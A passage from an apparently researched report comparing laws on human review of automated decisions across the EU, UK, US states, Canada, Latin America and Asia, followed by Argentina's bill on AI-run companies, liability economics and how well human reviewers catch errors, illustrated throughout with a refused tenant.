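Another amendment affects anyone who repurposes a general chatbot. An agency that uses one to score tenants' creditworthiness probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must design the oversight itself. The chatbot's original provider must help with documentation and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which a cautious provider will do in its terms.

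### Standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Only one standard had been published when the timeline was last updated in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a provider meets the human oversight requirements.

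The oversight standard is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October 2026. The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, and includes a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. This fits the reading that Article 14 does not require approval of each output. For biometric matches, the draft covers technical ways to prevent unreviewed results and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

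The final standard will largely determine what providers do in practice, so it matters who writes it and how openly. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in that work. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the guidelines' scope but set no date for publishing them.

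### Whether anyone can measure oversight

The Act clearly calls for human oversight but is less clear about what users of AI systems must do, as *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, complains. A more serious objection is that no authority can measure whether a company complies. Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch, how long she should have for each case or how many cases she may handle at once. An inspector can check that the stop button works, but not whether anyone would press it when needed. Companies might therefore satisfy the law with manuals and training certificates while continuing to issue wrong refusals.

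Companies can still test their overseers, even though the Act sets no figure. Suppose the agency gives its clerk 1,000 files, including 50 in which it has planted wrong refusals. If she corrects 30 of them, her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, is 60%. If she also changes 19 of the 950 correct outputs, her false override rate is 2%. The draft standard has clauses on testing for automation bias, on reaction times and on overload. Courts are also used to vague terms, and the Amsterdam court judged Uber's reviewers without a numerical threshold.

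This shows that oversight can be measured, but not what result is good enough. In 10,000 decisions, a clerk who catches 60% of errors leaves 400 wrong decisions if the program errs in one case out of ten, and four if it errs in one out of a thousand. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk but does not specify how many wrong decisions are acceptable. A provider's test on rested volunteers also reveals little about how a tired clerk with a heavy caseload will perform, and Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to run their own tests. Until a final standard or guidelines supply a benchmark, a deployer that tests its overseers with planted errors and keeps the results will have better evidence than one with only training certificates.

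## Human review rules in the UK, the Americas and Asia

Outside the EU, most general laws on automated decisions let software decide first and require human review only if somebody asks for it. They differ in what triggers the duty to review, when the review happens, who must carry it out and which cases are exempt. A letting agency operating in several countries might need a clerk to review every refusal in one, only disputed refusals in another, and none in a third.

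### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. The official annotations to *Automated individual decisionmaking* (2018), the parallel provisions for law enforcement, give the same date.

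The new articles are part of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision results from profiling. The rules still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but an organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent before it lets a program decide. It can rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data except the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

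The UK still prohibits fully automated significant decisions based on sensitive data, with two exceptions. Such a decision is allowed if the person explicitly consents, or if it is justified by a substantial public interest and is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

Article 22D gives ministers an unusual power to decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful. This could settle hard cases quickly, but a government could also classify a brief check as meaningful and so remove a whole class of decisions from the safeguards.

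The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a consultation on updated guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. The draft defines "decision" broadly, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, and requires human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. It also lists dynamic pricing among the practices that may affect people significantly. In an insurance example in *What is ADM*, the ICO classes a risk score as profiling and the use of that score to set a premium without meaningful human involvement as the automated decision. But in SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A tenant-screening company that only sells scores may therefore have fewer duties in the UK than in the EU.

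The ICO has reason to insist on active review. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft published with the guidance, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the regulator that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but its evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions alone. Where that was so, the employers owed candidates the safeguards without realising it.

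### California and Colorado

New rules take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027, but a human reviewer has a very different effect in each state. California's rules don't apply to a system with a good enough human reviewer.

California's regulations, made under the state's consumer privacy law, cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the test for human involvement is that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The test does not mention time for the review.

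A business whose system is covered must tell people about it before use. It must then either let them opt out in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision, so it can choose whether a person is involved before or after the decision. Some uses are exempt from this second requirement, such as a tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to perform in a job or course, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Small businesses are often outside the law, which applies only to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

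Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado hits reset AI regulation* (2026). The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance, health care or housing. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An organisation is not exempt just because a person reviews every output, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that, under the rules that implement the law, software may be covered if it filters or narrows the information that a decision-maker considers. A program that draws up a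 shortlist of five applicants would therefore probably be covered, even if a person makes the final choice.

Colorado requires human review only after an adverse outcome and only on request. The reviewer must be someone who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, is trained for the review, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". The last condition makes Colorado one of the few places where the law treats automation bias as a defect in the review itself. The EU's AI Act requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias.

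However, the organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Rules adopted by the state's Department of Law on 19 November 2026 list relevant factors, including the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and the availability of qualified staff. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that an organisation must support a refusal with specific evidence. An August draft was more detailed. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, it presumed that review was due for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, barred the reviewer from using automated decision tools, and allowed 45 days for the review. The state revised that draft before adopting the rules, so organisations should check the final text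 before relying on any of these points.

It is uncertain when enforcement will begin. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until 17 December, to file that motion and may decide not to. Individuals cannot sue under the Act.

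### Canada's impact levels and Quebec's Law 25

Canada's federal government decides in advance which kinds of decision need a human. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the civil service, last made major revisions in June 2025. The directive binds federal departments, not companies, and covers systems that make or contribute to administrative decisions. Before using a system, the department answers a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

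| Level | Score, as a share of the maximum | Typical effect of the decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Above 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

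Levels III and IV require a human in the loop. At every level, the department must tell people about the automation, explain the decision and inform them of any way to challenge it.

The questionnaire also awards points for precautions such as consultation, data checks and audits. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its impact score. A system that starts at 55%, in level III, then drops to level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. This rewards careful design, but precautions such as data testing do not make a decision any easier to reverse.

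Private companies in most of Canada come under a federal privacy law that contains no rule on automated decisions. Quebec is the main exception. Its Law 25 added section 12.1 to the province's private-sector privacy act, in force since 22 September 2023, and created a similar rule for public bodies. Section 12.1 applies to any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, however small its effect. The company must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must also disclose the information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The person must have the chance to submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision, but the section does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it.

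### Brazil, China and South Korea

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) gives people a right to have solely automated decisions that affect their interests reviewed, but it does not require the reviewer to be human. Article 20 did require a human reviewer when Congress passed the law in August 2018. A presidential decree removed the words "by a natural person" that December, before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress voted to restore human review in a weaker form that would have let the data protection authority take account of a company's size, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause and Congress let the veto stand. The government argued that the requirement would make many business models unworkable, especially for start-ups, and would disrupt credit-risk analysis.

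The LGPD has applied since September 2020 without the human review requirement. A company can answer a request for review by running another program, or perhaps the same one with corrected data. Automated review can fix some refusals caused by wrong data, but a program that weighs a factor badly will probably do so again. The pending AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would partly restore the requirement. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, qualified by the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

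China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since 1 November 2021. Under Article 24, a person whose rights and interests an automated decision significantly affects may demand an explanation and may reject a decision made only by automated means. The article does not specify what must happen after a rejection. If the organisation still wants to decide, a person presumably has to take part, but the law sets no deadline and no standard for that person's authority or skill.

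Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024, gives people a similar right over fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. If someone objects, the organisation must normally stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a human process the case again. The right does not apply to decisions based on consent, a legal provision or a contract, though people can still ask for an explanation of these decisions. It also does not apply to automatic administrative acts by public authorities.

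South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties that do not depend on a request. Operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes energy, health care, hiring and loan screening, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it. This requirement resembles the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act but is much shorter. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

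### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | When review happens | Who must review | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, on request | A human acting for the organisation | Separate, stricter rule for sensitive data |
| California, privacy regulations | A significant decision by technology that substantially replaces humans | Before it if the person opts out, or after it on appeal | On appeal, a human who can overturn the decision | Smaller businesses, some hiring and admission tools |
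| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | An adverse outcome that software materially influenced | After the decision, on request | A trained human with authority who considers primary evidence | Review that is not commercially reasonable, fraud prevention |
| Canada, federal Directive | A federal administrative decision at level III or IV | Before the decision | The official who makes the final decision | Levels I and II |
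| Quebec, Law 25 | Any exclusively automated decision using personal information | After the decision, through the person's observations | An employee in a position to review it | No express duty to reconsider |
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | After the decision, on request | Anyone or anything | Trade secrets limit the explanation |
| China, Article 24 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect | When the person refuses it | Not specified | None in the article |
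| South Korea, Article 37-2 | A fully automated decision with a significant effect | After the person objects | A human, if the organisation reprocesses the case | Consent, law, contract, automatic administrative acts |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operation of a high-impact system | Throughout its use | People whom the operator assigns | Systems outside the high-impact category |

### One refused tenant

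A rental agency might use a program to refuse an applicant for a flat because of her income, credit record and references, without anyone looking at her file. The agency would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR before it could do this.

In the UK, the refusal can go out without human review because income and credit records are not sensitive data. The applicant can then ask for a person to look at it. If her file shows that she receives a disability benefit and the program uses this information, the stricter rule probably applies, and the agency would need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

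In California, a local firm with a few hundred flats is probably small enough to be exempt, but a national landlord must offer the applicant an opt-out or a human appeal. Colorado's law will apply to both. Within 30 days of the refusal, the agency must explain the program's role and her rights, and she can then request a review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the agency to disclose her score and the data behind it. The agency could have met this requirement by naming her credit score and length of employment, but not by citing "internal standards".

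Colorado would also protect her if the agency accepted her but asked for two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because the program rated her likely to damage the flat. The August draft used almost this example. California probably would not protect her in this case, because its rules cover only the provision or denial of housing, and she got the flat.

The Canadian Directive does not help her against a private agency. If a federal department were allocating homes to its own staff, the program could refuse her if the system were rated level II, but only an official could do so at level III. In Montreal, the private agency must tell her that a program made the decision and let her put her case to an employee who can review that decision. In Toronto, the federal privacy law gives her no such right.

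If an agency's software refuses a woman a flat in São Paulo, the agency must review the refusal if she asks, but it can leave the review to software. In Shanghai she can reject the automated refusal if losing the flat counts as a significant effect on her rights and interests. In Seoul the agency would probably rely on the contract exception, because it scored her after she applied for the tenancy. She would then be entitled only to an explanation. South Korea's AI Basic Act is unlikely to add much. Tenant screening may count as high-impact because it resembles loan screening, but the Act's duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, and an agency that uses a purchased tool may not be one of them.

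None of the rights to later review clearly requires the agency to keep the flat empty while she waits. Colorado's August draft came closest, since it would have required organisations to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible.

### Three models of human review

Most of these rules follow one of three models. The EU's Article 22 and the UK's rule on sensitive data prohibit solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK's general rule, Colorado's law and Brazil's Article 20 give people a right to review on request, and Quebec gives a weaker version of that right. Canada's Directive scales the duty of human involvement to the decision's impact. China's rule and South Korea's data law are closest to review on request, because their protections apply only once the person objects. California lets businesses choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

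The main arguments for review on request are that it saves staff time and can bring in new information. If the agency refuses a thousand applicants and the clerk needs ten minutes for each file, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. If only the thirty people who complain get a review, it takes five hours. Those people may also tell her something that isn't in the file, such as that a debt belongs to a former partner. But if fifty of the refusals are wrong and only one in ten of the people wrongly refused complains, even a perfect reviewer corrects only five errors, while a clerk who reads every file and catches 60% of the errors corrects thirty.

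Under this model, how many people learn of their right and use it can matter more than how skilled the reviewer is. This is a good argument for Quebec's duty to disclose the automation when announcing the decision, and for including specific reasons in the notice.

A prohibition with exceptions also protects people who never complain. But reviewing every case is expensive, which tempts organisations to employ reviewers who approve everything. Broad exceptions can also undo the protection. South Korea's contract exception, for example, removes the right to refuse in many of the transactions where people would most want it.

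Grading by impact focuses human review on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and lets a department automate routine approvals without claiming that someone reads them. The department must also consider potential harm before it buys the system. However, it answers the questionnaire itself and has an interest in a low score. The impact level also describes the system as a whole, although the system's effects can vary greatly from person to person. For example, a two-week delay in a payment may be trivial for most recipients but cause one of them to lose her home.

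For tenancies, a graded rule that requires human review before a refusal takes effect works better than a right to complain, because a flat goes to somebody else within days. A company can still grant a wrongly refused phone contract a month later, so review on request may be enough if the customer receives reasons with the refusal.

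## Argentina's proposal to rely on company liability

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would recognise companies run by AI without employees. The bill would make these companies pay for the harm their systems cause, but would not require a person to review their individual decisions. Filed in the Senate as PE-193/26, it has 277 articles and would replace the companies law in force since 1972. Most of it concerns matters such as registration, share capital and electronic records. The parts on automation are Article 14, a provision on the use of AI by a company's administrators, and Articles 258 to 265 on organisations that run on blockchains. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

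### What the bill provides

MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, a news report on the bill's arrival in the Senate, quotes the main parts of Article 14. An automated company does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Any type of company in the bill can have this status. According to the business newspaper El Cronista, the company must record the status in its articles of association and include "Automatizada" in its name. The article's only rule on harm is that the company is liable to third parties, with its assets, for damage caused by its algorithms or agents.

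Every company is already liable for its debts with its assets, so this rule changes less than it seems to. It does not exempt the company's owners or administrators from paying. It also leaves unclear whether the company is liable without fault. The text does not mention fault, which suggests strict liability. But Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code expressly uses the term "objective" where liability is strict, and a company could argue that Article 14 only identifies the defendant.

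If a letting agency in Buenos Aires replaced its clerk and supervisor with AI agents, it could become an automated company. An applicant it wrongly refused could claim compensation, but Article 14 would not entitle her to have a person read her file.

Articles 258 to 265 regulate decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. The technology must be essential to the organisation or its governance, so a company that only keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify. These articles set stricter rules for the people involved than Article 14 does. Under Article 260, only humans may serve as administrators, and the public register must record their appointment and departure. Article 261 requires the founding document to name the promoter, who sets up the DAO, and to describe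 how the software ensures that only identified members can acquire or transfer tokens.

A DAO pays for harm out of its own assets, including harm from the way its software works. An administrator is personally liable for harm caused by intent, by abuse of powers, or by a breach of the law, the articles or the governing body's instructions. The promoter shares liability for commitments made while setting up the DAO, but only until it is registered. If a DAO that lends money miscalculates a year after registration and wipes out its customers' deposits, the customers can claim against the DAO and against an administrator who broke a rule, but not against the promoter in that role. Article 263 would at least help them find out what the DAO owns, because it requires the DAO's digital records to be publicly verifiable and to allow anyone to reconstruct its finances.

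### Whether a human had to run the company

Accounts of the original bill conflict. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reported on 3 July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who read the bill as allowing boards of AI agents instead of humans.

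The wording supports the first reading, though not conclusively. Article 14 removes staff from a company's *ordinary operation*, whereas administrators direct the company and need not be its employees. The article also applies to companies of the types in the bill, so the rules on who administers each type should still apply. The provision on administrators lets them use AI to make decisions but does not release them from supervising the outcome, which makes sense only if the administrator is someone other than the AI. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot owe duties or pay damages.

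The main argument for the second reading is that the bill expressly requires human administrators for DAOs, while Article 14 has no such clause. A court could infer that the omission was deliberate. El Cronista draws the same contrast.

The answer makes little difference to the refused applicant. An administrator who supervises outcomes might look at complaint figures once a month and never see an application, and so would be out of the loop for her case.

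### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee held its first hearing on 24 June, when Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation and the bill's main sponsor, presented it with two other officials. Work then stalled until a second hearing on 11 August, whose invitees included company lawyers, a prosecutor, the head of the anti-money-laundering unit and technology entrepreneurs, according to El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral*.

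At the third hearing, on 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the government's senators, announced a concession that would require automated companies to have an identifiable person responsible for them. El Cronista reports that allied parties had demanded this so that nobody could hide behind a program or the company's own assets, and that Sturzenegger agreed and helped draft the change.

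It is unclear whether that person has to be human. El Cronista describes the responsible persons as "identifiable human" ones, and Bullrich spoke of physical persons. But La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes her as saying that the administrative body should include at least one *legal* person with the competence to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If the final text allows that, an automated company could appoint a firm with no money as its responsible person, and a claimant would gain a second defendant who cannot pay. The amendment's wording was still under discussion when she spoke.

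Congress ended its ordinary sessions on 30 November without enacting the companies bill. The president called extraordinary sessions for 1 to 31 December, but the bill is not among the eleven agenda items listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*. Both chambers may take up only the listed matters in such sessions, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). Unless the president adds the bill, Congress cannot return to it before ordinary sessions resume on 1 March 2027. Nobody can form an automated company under Article 14 in the meantime. Argentine law still assumes that every company has people behind it, directly or through other companies that humans represent, as El Cronista explained before the government sent the bill.

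### The arguments for and against the bill

Milei and Sturzenegger presented the plan in an article in the *Financial Times*, where Milei described companies whose agents or robots could "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The government's main argument is that the plan would attract firms that other countries' rules discourage. Several lawyers told CNA that no other country has a legal category for companies run by AI. One lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires had received more than a dozen enquiries from entrepreneurs, but a government representative said that no company or investment was yet connected to the bill. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, doubted that the bill would turn Argentina into an AI hub unless talent moved there too.

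Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, plays down its novelty, pointing to supermarkets without cashiers as automated companies that already exist in some form. If he is right, the bill mainly names something that is already legal.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that it would be hard to deter AI systems from breaking the law, because the heaviest penalty, prison, has no effect on them. According to Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial*, Sturzenegger answered him in the Senate that he saw no reason to think AI would be less safe than a human. He admitted that nobody knows whether the plan will work, but considered it worth trying.

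Sturzenegger was arguing about how often a system does harm, and Harari about what gives anyone a reason to prevent it. A system can be safer than the average employee and still do avoidable damage if its owner saves money by not testing it. But companies can't go to prison today either, and the law deters crime by punishing the people who act for them. Harari's objection is strongest if no person acts for the company. Even a human administrator may be hard to punish, because many offences require intent or knowledge and the administrator may not know what an AI agent did overnight.

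Argentine jurists have raised the same concern about civil claims. Ricardo Nissen, who twice headed the national companies inspectorate, told the Senate committee that the bill's main purpose was to keep business owners from having to answer for anything, according to La Nación's *Senado*. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argues that the law has long accepted limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested when the company cannot pay, but has never accepted that nobody is responsible for what a company does. This objection goes too far, since a claimant could always sue the company itself, but a more serious problem is that the company might not be able to pay.

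Proof is another difficulty, which Diario Judicial (2026) lists among the most delicate legal issues, along with the attribution of will and responsibility. A claimant suing an ordinary letting agency can call the clerk as a witness, but if the company is automated, she would depend on the company's own records. Article 14 does not require the company to record what the agents did.

One critic, the technical specialist Hugo Delboy, asked in an interview with Ámbito for standards for auditing and testing agents, limits on their autonomy, active supervision, liability insurance, a way to switch them off, and a rule on how far a person may intervene. Article 14 has none of these. The duty to supervise outcomes comes closest, but it does not specify what the administrator must check or how often.

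Some rival bills in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, go further. One, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs, but with human responsibility and safeguards for third parties. Ámbito's *La inteligencia artificial al mando*, which appears to mistake SIMOSO for the government's bill, reports that at least one responsible human would have to live in Argentina. The article warns that this person could become a scapegoat for systems trained and run on another continent, and that professionals might refuse to sign.

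Another bill in the Cámara de Diputados deals with the decisions themselves, covering automated systems that affect people's rights in the public sector and high-impact systems in private companies. It would exempt a system that only makes non-binding recommendations, if a person with the authority to depart from them actually makes the final decision and the system does not restrict that person's options. A program that shortlists tenants would not be exempt, because it restricts those options. Of the Argentine proposals, this one is closest to the EU's rules on human review. A third proposal, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would create a separate compensation regime for harm caused by AI.

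### What Argentine law already requires

Argentina has had a rule on automated decisions since 2000, and the companies bill would leave it in place. Article 20 of Law 25.326, the data protection law, forbids judges and public authorities to assess a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile, and any decision that breaks this rule is void. The wording closely follows the French law of 1978, but the French rule also covered private decisions. The Argentine rule does not, so a private letting agency may refuse someone based only on a personality profile, which a public housing office may not do.

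A 2019 resolution from Argentina's data protection authority lets the agency's applicant ask for the logic behind a solely automated decision that significantly harms her, but she cannot demand that a person make the decision again.

The bill therefore differs less from the EU approach than the debate about "companies without humans" suggests. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions by private companies, and Argentina had no equivalent before the bill. EU law does not require a company to have employees, and an EU company can let software run its ordinary operations if it meets the rules for each decision. The bill determines who pays for harm. It does not change the data protection law and sector rules that determine whether a person must review a decision. An Argentine automated company that rented out flats in Madrid to people in Spain would still have to comply with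 the GDPR.

Existing law also provides a basis for compensation. Article 1757 of the Civil and Commercial Code imposes strict liability for harm from dangerous things and from activities that are dangerous by their nature, the means used or the circumstances. Neither official authorisation nor having followed the proper precautions is a defence. Under Article 1758, the owner of a thing and anyone who controls or profits from it are liable for the harm it causes. Anyone who carries out, uses or profits from a dangerous activity, directly or through others, is liable for the harm from that activity.

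If an automated company's delivery robot knocks someone down, these articles probably make the company liable even if its engineers did everything right. They are less likely to cover the refused tenant, because a court may not regard scoring applications as a dangerous activity. Article 14 could help her if courts read it as imposing strict liability for any harm an AI agent causes.

Article 1758 might also make the company's owners liable, since they profit from the activity. But it does not apply where special legislation provides otherwise, and owners would argue that company law does so by limiting their liability. The bill could strengthen their argument, because Article 14 names only the company's assets.

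### Liability for AI in the EU

The EU also relies on compensation, but alongside human review. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can usually claim against an importer or another business in the EU.

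The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules address the problem of the missing witness, which Article 14 does not solve.

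A wrongly refused tenant gets no compensation under the directive, though, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. She would have to rely on national law or the GDPR's right to compensation.

A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help with such claims. It would have kept liability based on fault, but courts could have presumed that a breach of certain duties caused the AI system's output. These duties included designing high-risk systems for effective human oversight, so a provider that neglected Article 14 of the AI Act would have been easier to sue. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the link between oversight and compensation now depends largely on each country's own law.

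### When the company cannot pay

Liability can replace review only if it gives the company enough reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses cases where the harm exceeds what the person or company responsible can pay. A defendant in that position ignores the part of the loss it will never have to cover, so it takes too little care, engages in too much risky activity and has less reason to buy insurance.

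Suppose an automated company's robots store flammable goods beside a block of flats, with a 1% chance each year of a fire that causes $10 million of damage. An engineer who approves the dangerous moves before the robots make them would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. She would prevent an average of $80,000 of damage a year (0.8% of $10 million), which is more than her salary. But if the company has assets of only $1 million, that is the most it can lose. She would then save the company an average of just $8,000 a year (0.8% of $1 million), so hiring her would cost it more than it saves.

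Under strict liability, this company would hire the engineer only if it had at least $6.25 million to lose. If it had to pay only when at fault, and hiring her counted as sufficient care, it would hire her with as little as $5 million to lose, because doing so would remove its liability altogether. Fault-based liability can therefore make a poorly funded company more careful than strict liability would, but the neighbours then get nothing if a fire happens despite her work.

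Automated companies are particularly likely to have few assets, because they can rent computing power, lease robots and pay out their profits. An owner with several risky businesses can also put each in a separate company. The bill treats a company's nominal capital as a poor guarantee for creditors and, according to El Cronista, relies instead on actual assets, solvency, liquidity and the liability of those who act for the company. This helps only if somebody checks the assets before any harm occurs.

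The remedies have very different effects on the engineer's job. The table shows the annual savings from hiring her for $50,000 for whoever would have to pay under each remedy.

| Who pays for the fire | Yearly saving from hiring her | Worth hiring her? |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone, with $1 million | $8,000 | No |
| The company and an administrator who has $500,000 | $12,000 | No |
| The company and a second company that has $1 million | $16,000 | No |
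| An insurer, at a premium that reflects the risk | $80,000 | Yes |
| An insurer, at the same premium with or without her | $0 | No |

Compulsory insurance works if it covers the full $10 million and the insurer checks what the company does. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $100,000 a year without the engineer and $20,000 with her. The company would hire her to get the lower premium. If it could not afford either the higher premium or the lower one plus her salary, it would have to close. That is the right result, because the business would be costing its neighbours more than it earns.

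If the insurer cannot tell whether anyone approves the moves, it charges every company the same premium, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The neighbours would still be paid, and the UK likewise relies on insurers to compensate people injured by self-driving vehicles. But insurers have almost no claims history for automated companies in general, and a fault in one widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so some insurers might refuse to cover them.

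Personal liability looks weak in the table because most people have little money compared with a loss of $10 million. It may work better in practice, since losing a house is worse for an administrator than losing the same sum for a large company. An administrator without shares also pays for the engineer with the company's money, so if hiring the engineer protects her from personal liability, she has good reason to do it even when the owners would rather save the $50,000. But owners can respond by appointing someone with nothing to lose, and a person with no real control may take the blame. The amendment that Bullrich announced would therefore do more for safety if the responsible person had to be a human with real authority over the system and the company also had to carry insurance.

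Liability also deters less when few of the people harmed make a claim. The letting agency can easily afford to compensate one refused applicant, but if only one wrongly refused applicant in ten claims, it pays for a tenth of the harm it does. This weakens its incentive to avoid wrongful refusals as much as if it could pay only a tenth of every claim. Insurance does not solve this problem, because an insurer pays only the claims that people make.

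All of this assumes that the engineer prevents four fires out of five. If she prevents only two out of five, because she is tired or has learned to trust the robots, the chance of a fire falls from 1% to 0.6% and she prevents $40,000 of damage a year on average. That is less than her salary, so even a fully insured company would be right not to hire her.

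## How well human reviewers catch errors, and what improves their work

In recent tests, people supervising AI agents caught an even smaller share of errors than the tired engineer at the robot warehouse, who prevented two out of five fires. In one test, software testers stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands an agent asked them to approve. But reviewers do much better at some tasks than others, and how an organisation sets up their work can make it easier or harder.

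### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to do the wrong thing (an error of commission) or to fail to act (an error of omission). Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) mentions both. The letting clerk commits an error of commission if she approves a refusal because the score is low, even though the payslips in front of her show that the program misread the applicant's income. She commits an error of omission if the program has merged the credit records of two people with the same name and she doesn't check them because no warning appeared.

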